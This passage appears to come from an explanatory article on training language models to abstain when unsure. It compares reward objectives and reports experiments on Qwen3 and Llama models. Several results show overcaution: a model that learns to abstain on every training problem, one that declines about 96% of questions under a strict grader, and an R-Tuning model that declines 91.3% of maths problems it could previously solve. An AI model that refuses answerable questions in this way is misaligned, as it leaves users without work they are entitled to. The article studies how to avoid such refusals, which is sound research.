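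Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes failed badly with these rewards. When c was 0.4, Qwen3 1.7B learned to abstain on every training problem. Early in training, a model may solve only 20% of the problems it attempts, so abstaining earns twice as much as trying. As it tries less often, it has fewer successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal also shrinks towards zero as one kind of response becomes dominant, so a model that nearly always abstains has little chance of recovering.

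Their solution is to maximise

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight. Suppose a model abstains 99% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time, with c at 0.4. Raising the success rate to 2% adds 0.006 to the ordinary expected reward but 0.42 to the new objective. By the end of training with the new objective, the 1.7B model answered 21% of problems correctly and abstained on 58%.

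The new objective also allows more guessing than the threshold rule. If each attempt at a problem has probability s of success and the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, the objective is highest when the model attempts the problem in a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of its responses, or in all of them if s is at least c. With c at 0.8 and s at 0.2, that fraction is a quarter, while under the threshold rule the model would always abstain.

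In the main experiments, one model learned five levels of caution from phrases added to the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for c = 0.8. This is like stating the error penalty in the question, but without a number. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4B model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious level to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. So at the most cautious level, no more than about 18% of its responses were right, and at best two thirds of the answers it gave were correct. That is a large improvement, but still below the 80% that a threshold of 0.8 requires.

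Arora and colleagues also compared their method with the calibration reward from Damani and colleagues, using a confidence cut-off to decide when to abstain. Their own method gave more right answers at the same error rate. When they used the calibration reward, the 4B model's accuracy on AIME peaked about halfway through training and then fell, while its confidence scores kept improving. Damani and colleagues' proof shows which responses earn the most reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce them.

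The caution learned from maths carried over to AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with missing context. Abstention F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen3 model of similar size. But F1 can rise when a model declines more questions, even at random, so the gain doesn't prove that the model became better at choosing when to abstain. The model also gives the same "I don't know" for both causes, and AbstentionBench doesn't require it to identify the right one.

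### When rewarding abstention goes wrong

The collapse to constant abstention shows that a reward for any abstention can teach a model to decline complete questions, including ones it could have learned to answer. A milder version of the problem occurs when the reward for abstaining is too high for the intended use. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2. This threshold is 0.5 when a is 0 and 0.75 when a is 0.5. When a is 1, the model should answer only if it is certain.

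Wei and colleagues tested three values on Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages. The last two columns of the table show the score per 100 questions at two error penalties, with abstentions scored as 0.

| Reward for abstaining in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
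| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a positive reward for abstaining encourages excessive abstention. That is true when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, because the model loses 6.1 points of right answers to avoid 3.6 points of errors. But a reward of +0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 3, and at that penalty the same model scores best. Whether it abstains too much therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

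A strict grader can have the same effect as too high a reward. When Wei and colleagues used simple rules instead of a language model to grade answers during training, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rules couldn't recognise partly correct answers or subtle differences, so answering probably almost never earned a reward.

Rewarding each kind of abstention separately would reduce the risk. Ren and colleagues' training method does this by deducting a point when a model says that a complete question lacks information. An unwarranted "I don't know" is harder to detect, because the grader has to know whether the model could have answered.

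The clearest check is to test a trained model on a subject it already handled well. Wei and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training Llama 3.1 8B only on factual questions. Before training, the model got 83.0% of the problems right. They compared their three-level reward with R-Tuning, an older method that uses fixed examples. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, trained the model to reply "I don't know". The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the maths problems and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.
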